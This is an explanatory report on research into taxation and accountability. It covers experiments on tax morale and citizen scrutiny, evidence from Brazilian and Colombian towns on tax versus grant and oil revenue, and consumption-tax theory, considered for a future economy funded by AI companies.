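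In 2014, Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal reviewed the research on tax morale. Whether people pay tax may depend on their sense of duty, what their neighbours do, or the attitudes of the culture they grew up in. They may also pay in return for what the state gives them, even though they would be better off keeping the money and using services that others pay for. This last motive, reciprocity, matters most here because it depends on what the government does.

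In 2020, the economist Timothy Besley built a model of the state based on reciprocity. Some citizens in the model are civic-minded and pay taxes voluntarily if the government spends the money on public services. Others are materialists who pay only as much as they have to. Over time, people adopt whichever attitude leaves its holders better off. If political institutions keep the government from spending the money on a favoured few, civic-minded people do well and become more common, so more people pay and the government can afford better services. Where institutions are weak, civic-minded people get little for their money, and voluntary payment can die out.

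Some evidence suggests that services make people more willing to pay. *Where Do My Tax Dollars Go?* (Giaccobasso, Nathan and colleagues, 2022) summarises research from Carrefour, Haiti, where tax payments rose by 27% after the town collected more rubbish in randomly chosen blocks. In a town in Argentina, officials held a draw among people who had paid their taxes, publicly praised the 400 winners and built pavements near their homes. The winners paid more reliably afterwards, though the praise may have influenced them as much as the pavements did.

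### Town halls by phone in Freetown

If being taxed makes people want a say, giving them a say in spending might make them more willing to pay. Grieco, Kamara and colleagues (2025) tested this in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, in *Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States*. The city's mayor, Yvonne Aki-Sawyerr, was carrying out a large reform of the property tax, which two of the researchers had helped to lead. The city had registered fewer than half of its roughly 105,000 properties before the reform. The reform increased the total tax owed fivefold and tripled tax collections in its first year.

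The experiment covered 3,618 owners of more valuable properties who used WhatsApp. The researchers paired owners who gave similar survey answers and invited one member of each pair to a "digital town hall". In early 2021 the 1,457 who joined spent several weeks in group chats with other owners from their part of the city. They discussed local problems, then sent proposals to the mayor and their local councillor, who answered by video. They then voted on how to spend about $1,500 in their area. Water projects won in 28 of the 30 areas.

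Builders finished almost all the projects by the end of the year. Owners who had not been in the chats could also use the new taps and pumps, so the experiment compares people who had a say with people who got the same services without one. Only those with a say got a phone call telling them the work was finished.

The researchers paid for the projects from their research budget because the city could not afford them. They did not tell the participants, 84% of whom believed that the city had paid. Most of those thought the money had come from taxes, so to them the projects looked like the exchange of taxes for services that the theory describes.

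The town halls improved people's opinion of the city government on all nine of the study's measures, including whether it listened and how well it spent money. Opinions about corruption first got worse, perhaps because people expected officials to steal the new funds, and improved only after the projects appeared. But participants did not pay more tax. In 2022, 29.1% of owners in the comparison group paid something. The estimated effect of joining a town hall was a fall of 1.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 2.3 points.

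This average combines two opposite effects. Joining a town hall raised the share who paid by 7.4 percentage points, from 23.3%, among supporters of the mayor's party, but lowered it by 4.0 points among everyone else. Only about a quarter of the owners said they supported the mayor's party, so the smaller fall among the rest cancelled the gain.

Grieco and colleagues think the chats taught people where the parties stood. The mayor told participants that their taxes would pay for services, while the national government, controlled by a rival party, opposed the reform. Taking part also made people more interested in politics, and so more likely to hear both sides. The mayor's supporters became keener on paying more tax for better services, and other people became less so.

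This explanation fits committed opponents better than it fits the largest group, the 30% of owners who supported no party. They had no party line to follow, yet the estimated effect on their payments was also negative. The researchers describe the analysis by party as exploratory, so it needs repeating elsewhere. The finding that giving owners a say did not raise payment overall is much firmer. It is a problem for any theory that people pay more simply because they think better of their government, because people in Freetown who had become more satisfied with the council still withheld their money when they disagreed with its tax policy.

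### Parents and other homeowners in Dallas County

In both African cities, most owners did not pay the tax. In Dallas County, Texas, the property tax is old and almost impossible to escape, and only 0.42% of the 2,110 homeowners whom Giaccobasso and colleagues studied failed to pay it. Homeowners there can, however, legally try to reduce their bill by appealing against the official value of their home, which is partly a matter of judgement. Most appeals lead to a lower bill.

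In spring 2021, when owners could file appeals, the researchers asked them what share of their tax went to local public schools. The average guess was 37%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Property Taxes to Fund Schools*, but the true figure is about 50%. The researchers then told a random half of the owners the correct share for their own bill, and checked county records to see who appealed.

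| Share of owners who appealed | Not told the true share | Told the true share |
|---|---|---|
| With children in local public schools | 34% | 30% |
| Without | 29% | 32% |

Parents with children in these schools learned that they were getting more for their taxes than they had thought, and became less inclined to dispute the bill. The other owners learned that more of their taxes went to something they did not use. Giaccobasso and colleagues estimate that raising the share people believe goes to schools by 10 percentage points lowers appeals by about 4 points in the first group and raises them by nearly 3 points in the second. Owners' reciprocity thus depended largely on their own benefit. Since only a quarter of the households had children in the schools, the information slightly increased appeals overall.

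It may also help explain why letters that appeal to taxpayers' consciences have had so little success. Giaccobasso and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 trials that found such appeals ineffective on average, while warnings about enforcement worked. The same letter may please some readers and annoy others, as the town halls in Freetown seem to have done.

The homeowners in the experiment were not typical. Only 2.7% of those the researchers invited took part, and the invitation promised instructions on how to appeal, which probably attracted people who already wanted to appeal. The county's schools are also mostly good, so parents elsewhere might be less pleased to learn how much they pay for theirs. Still, the experiment shows that people can respond to a tax they have paid for years if they learn something new about it.

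### Tax morale when companies pay

Before 2016, Kananga's provincial government already relied on a few companies for revenue, and most residents had never heard of its tax ministry. Poverty and war contributed a lot to this, so a rich country that came to rely on AI companies would not end up in the same condition. But the campaign suggests that a government that relies on a few companies could get its people's attention with a small tax. The property tax supplied less than 5% of the province's revenue, yet the request for it led people across the city to question the finance minister.

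A rich country could keep such a tax on purpose, even if companies funded nearly all government spending. Each household might receive a modest yearly bill with an account of what the government had spent. A bill this small would give people a reason to complain but very little bargaining power, since the government could manage without the money. People might realize that refusing to pay made no difference, and the Kananga experiment was too short to show whether they would then lose interest.

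Tax morale would also matter less for raising revenue, because a household's sense of duty cannot make a company pay, and companies have accountants and lawyers to minimise what they owe. Companies may have their own form of reciprocity and pay more readily for things they use. Dallas homeowners without children in the public schools objected to paying for those schools, and an AI company might likewise accept taxes that fund power lines but resist taxes that fund pensions. This is a guess, and Weigel and Kabue Ngindu point out that researchers have done little work on how taxing firms changes their political behaviour.

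People's views on tax could still affect how firmly a government deals with these companies. Voters who believe that everyone who benefits from the state owes it something may support a government that pursues a company for unpaid tax, even if the company threatens to leave. In Freetown, though, the town halls divided opinion on taxation mostly along party lines, and a fight with a large company could easily divide voters the same way.

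A government would also have to want its citizens' attention. Kananga's governor sent out the tax collectors only after the province had lost its diamonds. A government with plenty of money from AI companies would have to send out collectors without needing the revenue, knowing that residents would complain to them about the roads.

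## Experiments on whether people watch tax money more closely

The campaign in Kananga asked people to pay a real tax, but it also sent officials to their doors and made them aware of a government they had barely noticed before. Games played for small sums of money can isolate the effect of the tax. A leader controls a shared fund and decides how much of it to keep, and a citizen can pay a little to have the leader fined. Nobody receives the fine, and the players are anonymous and never meet the same partner twice, so a citizen who cared only about money would never pay to impose one. The researchers vary where the fund came from. If citizens punish leaders more readily when it came from a tax, the tax has made them more demanding.

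### Wanting a loss back

Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, ran such games with 371 people from poor neighbourhoods of Kampala, Uganda. In the tax game, the citizen received a "wage" of 1,000 shillings, worth about $0.40. The experimenters took 500 as a tax, doubled it and gave the leader 1,000. In the grant game, the citizen received only 500, and the leader's 1,000 came from outside. Either way, the citizen had 500 shillings and the leader 1,000 when the leader chose how much to pass on. The citizen could then spend 100 shillings to take 400 from the leader.

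Citizens said which amounts would lead them to pay to have a fine imposed. Their punishment threshold, the smallest amount they would accept without a fine, was 13% higher in the tax game, averaging 460 shillings compared with 408 in the grant game.

Martin explains this by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In Martin's theory, people compare what they end up with to their income before tax. For people who pay no tax, anything the government provides is a gain. Taxpayers start out behind, and public spending only wins back what they lost. They punish the government if

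*β* × *L* > *c*,

where *L* is how much worse off they feel because the government kept money for itself, *β* is the satisfaction they get from punishing it for each unit of *L*, and *c* is what punishing costs them.

Suppose that losses count twice as much as gains, and that a government has 500 shillings for each citizen but spends only 300 on them. An untaxed citizen has gained 300 instead of 500, so *L* is 200. A citizen who paid the 500 in tax is 200 behind instead of even, so *L* is 400. If *β* is 0.4 and punishing costs 100, punishing is worth 80 to the untaxed citizen, who does not punish, and 160 to the taxpayer, who does.

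People might also punish more because they think leaders should be stricter with tax money in general, whoever paid it. Martin tested this with 649 other people by letting an observer who had paid no tax and had no share in the fund decide on the fine. Observers' thresholds were practically the same in both games. This is discouraging for a country that relies on taxes from AI companies, because its citizens would also be watching somebody else pay. Unlike the observers, though, they would have a claim on the money.

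The sense of loss also seems to carry over to other money. Each person played both games. Those who played the grant game first raised their threshold by 31 shillings in the tax game, while those who played the tax game first set about the same threshold in both. A small tax might therefore make people more watchful of a budget that comes mostly from elsewhere, although in this experiment the effect only had to last from one game to the next.

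Martin also showed people in nine Ugandan districts pairs of imaginary officials accused of embezzlement and asked which one they would rather see punished. They chose officials who had stolen taxes 62% of the time and officials who had stolen foreign aid 42% of the time. Real events in 2012 followed a similar pattern. When almost $20 million of aid vanished from the prime minister's office, Martin found no reports of protests. When the town of Lira stopped collecting rubbish from its market, traders who paid market fees dumped buckets of it in front of city hall, and collection soon resumed. However, the traders may have protested because the rubbish was next to their stalls, not only because they had paid fees.

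### Earned money and money in hand

Tax money usually has two features that oil money lacks. People worked for it, and they held it before the government took it. Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, separated these features in an online game with Americans. Participants sorted pictures for five or ten minutes and ended up with $1 of their own. The leader controlled a further $2 and could invest any part of it in a common pool, which grew by half and was then shared equally. For each amount the leader might invest, the citizen decided whether to spend 5 cents to reduce the leader's earnings by 50 cents.

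Sjursen measured how demanding citizens were by the largest investment they would still punish. The last column shows how much each source of money raised this threshold compared with a windfall, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another).

| Source of the leader's $2 | Had people worked for it? | Had they held it first? | Increase in willingness to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
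| Windfall | No | No | – |
| Earnings paid straight to the leader | Yes | No | 0.04 |
| Windfall paid to the players, then taxed | No | Yes | 0.13 |
| Earnings paid to the players, then taxed | Yes | Yes | 0.19 |

When citizens had both earned the money and held it before it was taxed, the average citizen punished investments of up to 37% of the fund, compared with 30% for a windfall. If taxation had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The two smaller increases could easily be chance. Sjursen concludes that people become more demanding only when work and possession are combined, and advises governments that want watchful citizens to tax earned income and collect the tax after people have been paid.

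The experiment does not establish that taxing the income of a household that lives on state payments would do less to make it watchful than taxing a wage. The increase for taxed earnings is only 0.06 larger than the increase for taxed windfalls, and each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2. The separate effects of work and possession also add up to 0.17, almost the same as their combined effect, so there is little sign that either effect depends on the other. By Sjursen's own account, the "wage" in Martin's game was unearned, yet taxing it made Ugandans more demanding.

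Nobody in Sjursen's game lived on transfers, either. Those who received the windfall had just earned another dollar by working, and the windfall came only once, as a surprise. People who receive a payment every month may come to regard it as theirs, as pensioners often do, and resent a tax on it as much as a tax on wages.

If so, a government could make people more watchful without changing anyone's income. It could pay each household $30,000 and openly take back $5,000 in tax, instead of paying $25,000. The two are worth the same, as Martin's two games were, but the tax gives people a loss to notice. The tax would not give them any more power over the government, which could respond to a refusal to pay by cutting the transfer. Households might also soon think of $25,000 as their real income, and then they would no longer feel the tax as a loss.

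Experience of work may matter as well. In Sjursen's game, taxation made people with full-time jobs more demanding but did not have this effect on others. In Martin's, the threshold rose by 30% among men of 20 or older who earned wages, and hardly at all among teenagers. Comparisons between small groups often mislead, and Martin's adults may have responded because of their experience of paying tax rather than of work. But both results raise the possibility that taxes would provoke less scrutiny in a population where few people had ever held a job.

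The treatment in the second row of the table resembles a wage tax that employers withhold, and its effect was close to zero. Governments that give up withheld income tax may therefore lose less public scrutiny than the older theories suggest, because much of that scrutiny may already be gone.

### Visible and hidden VAT

In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (2020), de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues used the Kampala game to compare a direct tax, which taxpayers hand to the government themselves, with an indirect tax, which a seller collects as part of the price. They ran 72 sessions, each with twelve citizens and four leaders. Citizens did a short task for a wage and bought a useful item, such as soap or rice, that normally cost 500 shillings. The leader then received 1,000 shillings, and the game continued as before.

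| Condition | What the citizen experienced | Threshold compared with windfall, shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall | Paid 500 for the item and no tax | – |
| Hidden VAT | Paid 1,000 for the item, having heard about the tax only in the group training | +28 |
| Direct tax | Paid 500 for the item, then handed over 500 in coins as tax | +43 |
| Visible VAT | Paid 1,000 for the item and watched 500 of it go to the leader as tax | +56 |

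Making the same VAT visible raised the threshold by 27.5 shillings, doubling its effect. The difference between the visible VAT and the direct tax is within the margin of error. In this game, the effect depended on whether people saw the tax, and paying it in a shop made little difference.

Afterwards, 69% of citizens in the visible condition knew where the leader's money had come from, compared with 30% in the hidden one. Those who saw the tax minded the high price of soap more. They also felt more strongly that the fund belonged to them, which the researchers call budget ownership, but this difference was small and statistically weak. The hidden tax still made people more demanding than a windfall did, perhaps because some worked out why soap had doubled in price.

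That tax was new, but real consumption taxes are usually old. De la Cuesta and colleagues argue that people get used to prices that include tax and stop thinking about the tax. In a national survey in 2018, they had Ugandans buy soap or phone credit at the normal price and then place themselves on a 21-rung ladder of well-being, starting from rung 10. On average, buyers moved up to 10.8. Those reminded by the interviewer that the price included tax moved down to 9.8, and those told the exact amount moved down to 7.6. If buyers had already been thinking about the tax, the reminder should not have changed their answers.

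The published version of *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, by de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, adds that only 38.5% of Ugandans in an earlier survey said they paid VAT, though practically everyone did. None of this evidence follows the same people over time, so it can't show how long people take to forget a tax, but it does show that old taxes are easy to overlook. Politicians seem to know this. The paper cites Amy Finkelstein's research on American toll roads, where politicians became more willing to raise tolls in election years once drivers paid electronically.

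Governments can make a VAT more visible by requiring shops to print it on receipts or show prices without it. But they have a reason not to, because people who notice the tax may watch more closely how it is spent.

### Direct and indirect taxes across countries

In their 2020 draft, de la Cuesta and colleagues also looked for the same difference in data on 195 countries from 1980 to 2018. They tested whether corruption, as experts rate it, fell in the year after a country came to rely more on direct or indirect taxes. The answer can depend on which other factors a statistical model includes, so they ran 3,003 models. Every model included the same eleven factors, such as income per person and civil war, and each added a different set of five from a list of fifteen, covering every possible set.

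Greater reliance on direct taxes was associated with less corruption in every model, and the link was statistically significant in 93% of them. For indirect taxes, the link was significant in 11%. An increase in direct taxes worth 5% of GDP was associated with a 2.4% fall in corruption, while a slightly smaller increase in indirect taxes was associated with a 0.24% fall.

In the published version, de la Cuesta and colleagues included between one and five extra factors in each model, for a total of 4,943 models, and added a measure of citizens' power to hold their government to account. The results for corruption were similar. Direct taxes had no link with citizens' power over the government, while indirect taxes were associated with less of it, so direct taxes still look better by comparison.

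Thousands of models make the result less dependent on one researcher's choices, but they all use the same countries and years, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands. Causation could also run the other way. Income tax is hard to collect if officials take bribes, so a government that becomes more honest may collect more of it.

These figures are also hard to apply to an automated economy because they count corporate income tax as a direct tax. A country that replaced its wage taxes with a tax on AI profits would look just as reliant on direct taxes as before, even if most people no longer paid them. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison whether any benefit comes from taxing many people or a few companies.

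By contrast, Jeffrey Timmons's 2005 article *The Fiscal Contract* found, according to de la Cuesta and colleagues' summary, that governments adopt policies that favour whoever bears the tax, whether the tax is direct or indirect. Both findings can be true, because a government that relies on VAT needs prosperous shoppers even if they don't notice the tax.

### Real governments and weaker results

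In all these games, punishing a leader is much easier than punishing a government. Martin's citizens earned about as much in a three-hour session as those with jobs made in a day, and imposing a fine cost them about a fortieth of that. Residents of Kananga gave up more than a day's household income to take part in meetings or submit evaluations. Fines in the games also always took effect, whereas voters and protesters need many others to join them. The leaders also hardly reacted. In Sjursen's game, 60% of them invested the whole fund and about a quarter kept it all, with no significant difference between tax money and a windfall.

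The participants were not typical citizens either. The Ugandans were volunteers from one city, and the Americans were online workers, a fifth of whom gave inconsistent answers about when they would punish. Sjursen left that fifth out of the main analysis but found similar results with them included.

Experiments about real governments have mostly found smaller effects. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) studied 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas, shortly before a local election. Some paid a simulated tax to the district and learned how much of its budget came from taxes. Others paid nothing and learned how much came from windfalls. People in the tax group were five percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget and six points more likely to use a postcard to tell the district head they were dissatisfied. But they were no more likely to send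 a postcard at all or to take part in politics in other ways. When Loomas and colleagues reran the analysis in 2022, they reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's page on the paper.

Paler also gave some people in both groups information about how the district spent its money. This made many of them think worse of the government, and those who believed the money was a windfall were no more forgiving of waste than those who believed it was tax. Publishing clear accounts may therefore prompt some of the scrutiny that a tax does, and a government can publish them whatever its source of revenue. But people have to read the accounts, and in Blora the windfall group was less interested in finding out how the money was spent.

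Experiments in Ghana and Uganda gave less support to the idea that people watch tax money more closely. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, used representative samples of citizens in both countries for *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019). An earlier version, *Taxation without representation* (2017), reports that about half of the participants signed petitions or donated money to have government spending scrutinised. They did so equally often whether the money came from taxes, oil or aid, even among those who paid taxes or were better off.

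The 2019 study suggests two explanations. VAT may hide how much people pay, and they may feel that all public money, including oil money, is theirs. The second explanation offers some hope for an automated economy, because people could then feel entitled to the proceeds without having paid anything in. *Owning It*, by de la Cuesta and colleagues, reports that in experiments in the same two countries, a stronger sense of ownership made people demand more.

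A recent experiment in Peru shows that it can be hard for a government to make people feel that public money is theirs. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (*Public Resources and Accountability*, 2024) surveyed 1,950 people in districts that received about as much from local taxes as from mining. They told some people that the mining money came from their district's own natural resources and was meant to compensate people like them. This did not significantly increase the feeling that the money was theirs. A similar message about taxes slightly increased it, but only among people who knew they paid at least two different taxes. In the group that heard no message, 42% said they had paid no tax in the past year.

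Neither message made people more likely to ask the mayor for a public meeting about the budget, or to give up a tenth of their survey payment to send the mayor a postcard. Among those who sent one, people who had heard that the budget came from taxes like theirs asked for more personal favours. Alvarado and colleagues had expected mining money to prompt such requests instead. The comparison used only 65 postcards, so the result may not hold up, but it fits with the parents in Dallas County, who judged their tax bill by what their own family got out of it.

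The messages in Peru were only a sentence or two long, and participants in the Peru, Ghana and Uganda experiments did not pay any tax. The collectors in Kananga demanded real money and raised political participation, but loss aversion cannot easily explain that increase, because most of those who participated had not paid the $2 tax. The threat of a loss may be enough to make people watch a government, but a tax included in the price of goods such as soap does not create that threat.

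## Brazilian towns that live on taxes, grants or oil money

Closer scrutiny from citizens matters only if it changes what governments do with the money. Brazil is a good place to test whether it does, because it has more than 5,000 municipalities under one constitution, each with an elected mayor and council. They run primary schools, share responsibility for local health care and control about a fifth of public spending. They collect some taxes, but most of their money comes from the state and federal governments, and some towns on the coast receive large royalties from offshore oil. Researchers have studied how towns spent extra money from each source, using events that raised revenue for reasons unrelated to how well a town was run.

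### Towns that learned to collect their taxes

Brazilian towns can tax services and urban property, but many do it badly. One study estimated that over 40% of urban property in the largest metropolitan areas was missing from the tax register. In 1998 the national development bank, BNDES, began offering towns cheap loans to modernise their tax offices. Towns used the loans to update registers, buy software, recover unpaid tax and make it easier to pay. They were not allowed to spend the money on schools or clinics.

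Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, studied the 339 towns that joined the programme by 2009. Comparing these towns with the rest could mislead, because a town that asks for help with its taxes may have an energetic mayor who would have improved the schools anyway. Gadenne therefore used the delay between a town's application and its first loan. Towns chose when to apply, but they waited between a couple of months and four years for the loan, depending on how quickly the state banks processed applications. If energetic mayors were the cause, taxes and schools should have started to improve when towns applied. They improved only once the programme started, even in the 57 towns that had waited two years.

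On average, the programme raised a town's annual tax revenue by 10 to 11 reais per resident, or about 10%. The one-time loans came to 9.6 reais per resident, so a town gained roughly the value of its loan every year.

Gadenne compared this money with a federal grant, the FPM, which towns can spend as freely as their own tax revenue. The size of the grant depends on a town's population bracket, so a growing town that crosses a threshold suddenly receives more.

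| | Extra local tax | Extra federal grant |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue per resident, reais a year | 10–11 | 12–14 |
| Classrooms per school-age child | up 4–5% | no change |
| Index of school quality | up a tenth of a standard deviation | no change |

The quality index covers equipment such as computers, libraries and internet connections. Towns spent nearly all the extra money in both cases, so they did not use the grants to pay off debt or cut taxes. The gain in classrooms was fairly large, given that the extra tax was only about 2% of a typical participating town's revenue. Towns added between 0.32 and 0.45 classrooms per thousand children, compared with the roughly 0.22 they could have added by dividing the money in their usual proportions.

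The evidence on health is less consistent. The 2016 paper finds no clear effect of either kind of money on the number of clinics, but *Taxing and spending* (Gadenne 2019), a short summary of the research, reports that tax revenue improved health facilities much as it improved schools.

### What larger grants did to mayors

Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used the same population thresholds to test whether grants affect corruption. Towns just above the first threshold, 10,189 inhabitants, are much like towns just below it but receive more money. Comparing the two groups avoids the problem that grants may go to poorer places or to mayors with good connections. The researchers measured corruption using federal audits of towns, which since 2003 have been chosen by public lottery, so the measure did not depend on who had attracted suspicion.

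They studied towns of up to about 51,000 people, where the grant supplies 40% of revenue and local taxes only 6%.

| | Average | Effect of 10% more grant money, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors with any irregularity in the audit | 79% | +4.7 |
| Mayors with severe irregularities | 46% | +7.3 |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 |
| Mayors who won when they ran again | 59% | +4 |

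Mayors thus became more corrupt and also more likely to keep their jobs. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the services a town provides are

*g* = *θ* × (*τ* − *r*),

where *τ* is the budget, *r* is what the mayor takes, and *θ* is the mayor's competence. Voters see the services but not the theft. They work out how competent the mayor is by dividing *g* by the money they think was left to spend.

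Suppose the budget is 100 and voters expect a mayor to take 10, but a mayor with a competence of 1 takes 20. The town gets 80 in services, and voters estimate the mayor's competence at 80/90, or 0.89. With a budget of 200 and everything else the same, they estimate it at 180/190, or 0.95, so the same theft does less than half as much damage to the mayor's reputation. Bigger budgets therefore tempt mayors to take more. The prospect of taking more also attracts weaker candidates, which makes the mayor easier to re-elect. In support of this account, when auditors' reports came out before an election, voters seem to have punished corrupt mayors less in towns just above a threshold than in towns just below one.

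The formula doesn't depend on where the budget came from, so extra tax revenue should tempt a mayor as much as extra money from any other source. Yet Gadenne found no increase in irregularities after towns joined the tax programme, though too few suitable towns were audited to compare taxes and grants directly. If that finding is right, taxation must restrain mayors in some way that the model leaves out.

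The federal government funds the grants from its income tax and a tax on manufactured goods, so residents help pay for them. But residents pay these taxes to the federal government, which divides the money among thousands of towns, so they cannot easily connect their payments to their own mayor's budget. A national tax on AI companies would have the same weakness if the money reached towns as grants.

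### Oil money that was hard to find

Brazil's offshore oil gives towns revenue that requires almost nothing from residents. The rigs are many miles out at sea, and a few large ports supply them. A town receives royalties if its boundaries, extended across the seabed, include part of an oilfield. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, found that this oil had almost no effect on the rest of the local economy. They could therefore treat it simply as extra money for the town government, and compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had no oil.

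For each extra real that oil brought in, town halls reported spending 18 centavos on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport, 10 on health and 5 on payments to households. In surveys and official records, the researchers found small improvements in some services, small declines in others and hardly any rise in household income. They call the gap between reported spending and results "missing money" and suspect embezzlement. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2009), Caselli and Michaels used press and police reports to show that very large oil output was associated with more allegations of crime against mayors.

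The population of oil areas did not grow unusually fast, so sharing with newcomers does not explain why the benefits disappeared. However, the sample is small, and excluding the two areas with the most oil per person hardly changes the estimates but makes them very imprecise.

Some of the money may have gone into jobs at the town hall. Monteiro and Ferraz (2010), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, found that royalties led to many more municipal employees, no significant improvement in education or health services, and a large advantage for sitting mayors at the next election. Rabelo, at Brazil's Institute for Applied Economic Research, studied royalties from mining and hydropower as well as oil, and found that some kinds raised spending on health, education and investment but not on personnel, which conflicts with the finding about jobs. Rabelo's results don't explain where the missing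 money went, because Caselli and Michaels also found that reported spending rose.

### A tax increase the town did not choose

Colombia provides a cleaner test of whether the difference comes from the source of revenue or from the towns themselves. A national agency keeps the register of property values for most of the country and updates it a few towns at a time. Each update raises property tax bills sharply, and mayors have little control over its timing. Oil royalties rise and fall with the world price, which mayors don't control either.

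Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared the effects of property tax and oil royalties between 2005 and 2011. Extra property tax increased school enrolment, improved the quality of drinking water and made a town more likely to provide subsidised health insurance to all its poor residents. The same amount of oil money had effects close to zero, at most a tenth as large. Yet the law requires towns to spend royalties on education, health and water until they reach set targets, while they can spend most of their property tax as they like.

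Royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor, find them guilty and remove them from office. Property tax seemed to have the opposite effect, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why tax money went further

One explanation is that people know more about taxes than about grants. Homeowners can see when their tax bill goes up, but to find out whether the mayor has received a larger grant, they would need the federal total, the state's share and the latest population estimates. Gadenne found that taxes did significantly more for schools than grants did in towns without a local radio station, but the difference was not statistically significant in towns with one. Towns with radio stations differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. But it fits Paler's finding in Indonesia that clear accounts made people more critical of their district's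 government, whatever the source of its money.

There is less support for the suspicion that towns with higher taxes are simply better run. Some towns in Gadenne's programme also received extra grants because they crossed a population threshold, but the money did not improve their schools, even after the towns had modernised their tax offices. There were few such towns, but the Colombian evidence suggests the same. The property register updates there came from outside the towns, and they improved services even in towns that also received oil royalties.

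In Brazil, the grants varied less from year to year than taxes did, and in Colombia the oil towns showed no improvement even after seven years. Both findings weaken another possible explanation, that mayors hesitate to build schools with money that could soon stop. Gadenne allows that mayors may still trust taxes more, because they control tax collection but not the population estimates that determine their grants.

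Grants do not always fail. Litschig and Morrison found that the same Brazilian grants improved schooling and literacy in the 1980s, but Gadenne repeated their analysis for the 2000s and found no effect. Towns were much poorer in the 1980s, and crossing a threshold then brought a rural town about 2.5% of local GDP, compared with less than 0.3% later. A large windfall can evidently help a place that lacks the basics. Norway is another exception, because hydropower income there reduced the efficiency of town spending by less than other extra revenue did, according to Martínez's summary of work by Borge and colleagues.

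That leaves the two ties described at the start of this report, a government's financial interest in its people and the pressure taxpayers put on it. Better schools may attract residents and raise property values, which would bring in more tax later. Taxpayers may also complain more. In Colombia, protests about public services seemed to become more likely when property tax rose and less likely when royalties did, though again the difference could be due to chance. Gadenne had no data that could separate the effects of the two ties.

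Who starts to pay may also matter. The Brazilian programme worked mainly by finding new taxpayers. The city of Nova Iguaçu doubled the number of properties on its register and collected substantially more, although it cut its average property tax rate by nearly half. Gadenne cites research showing that middle-income Brazilians want more education spending than poorer ones do. Mayors may have built classrooms because the new taxpayers wanted them. If so, residents too poor to pay gained only because their children used the same schools.

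### When the grants shrink

If grants make taxes less necessary, towns should collect more tax when their grants shrink. Ferraz, Foremny and Santini (2024), in *Losing to Gain*, studied towns that a 2007 population count unexpectedly moved into a different grant bracket. Towns that dropped a bracket lost 9% of their grant on average. They replaced 97 centavos of every real they lost by collecting more local tax, which raised their tax revenue by about 43%. Towns that moved up gained 18%, spent more and did not change their taxes.

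The towns that lost money became more likely to use a register of property prices, and they paid their tax auditors more. They probably also pursued owners who had not been paying, since in some towns between 30% and 50% of urban owners pay nothing. The towns could have done all this before 2007, but they had not needed the money enough. Kananga's governor behaved similarly after losing the diamonds.

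German local governments that lost revenue mostly cut investment instead, according to research that Ferraz and colleagues cite. Within Brazil, tax collection rose more where elections were competitive and where the mayor had a college degree.

Towns also try harder to collect taxes when they can keep the revenue. In 2008 Brazil let municipalities take over collecting a federal tax on rural land and keep all the revenue instead of half. *Decentralization, Tax Administration, and Taxation* (Bragança, Britto and colleagues, 2025) compared towns that did so with towns that signed up but never got the system running. Revenue from the tax rose by more than 15% within five years, mostly because landowners declared higher values. Neither this study nor the one on lost grants measured whether towns spent the new money well.

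In Ferraz and colleagues' study, the towns that replaced their lost grants already had many properties and businesses on their tax registers. Towns with few registered taxpayers could not collect much more after losing the grant. A country that stopped taxing most of its people because AI companies were paying enough could have the same trouble replacing revenue if those companies left.

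## Saudi Arabia's consumption tax and the money the state pays out

A country that lost its wage taxes could tax what people spend, as more than 170 countries already do through VAT. Every household would still pay, so the government would not have to depend on a few companies. But a household can pay this tax with money the government has just given it. Around the start of 2018, Saudi Arabia introduced VAT and began sending cash to about half of its citizens.

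### Why economists would tax spending

Suppose someone has 100,000 in savings and will earn wages worth 300,000 in today's money over the rest of their life. A tax that adds 25% to every price takes 20% of everything they spend, so their 400,000 buys goods worth 320,000 before tax. The government could instead take 20% of the wages and 20% of the savings, which would also leave the person with 320,000.

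This is the equivalence that Korinek and Lockwood prove in general. If a constant consumption tax adds a share *τ* to prices, the matching tax rate on wages and existing wealth is

*τ* / (1 + *τ*).

If wages disappear, only the tax on wealth is left, and it falls on whoever owns capital when the tax begins.

Economists like this tax because it doesn't discourage saving. With the 25% tax, 1,000 buys goods worth 800 today. If the owner saves it for a year at 5% interest, it buys goods worth 840, so saving still earns 5%. A 20% tax on the interest would reduce that return to 4%. Korinek and Lockwood show that, under standard assumptions, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax and make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

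A government could also tax wealth directly, once. Korinek and Lockwood set this option aside because it looks like expropriation and because owners would have little reason to believe it would happen only once. But they acknowledge that an unexpected rise in a consumption tax is also a levy on existing wealth. Saudi Arabia raised its VAT from 5% to 15% in 2020, with seven weeks' notice. If shops passed on the whole increase, people's savings bought almost 9% less.

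People can avoid a very high consumption tax by buying on the black market or making things at home. If this limits how high the rate can go, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on the returns to capital.

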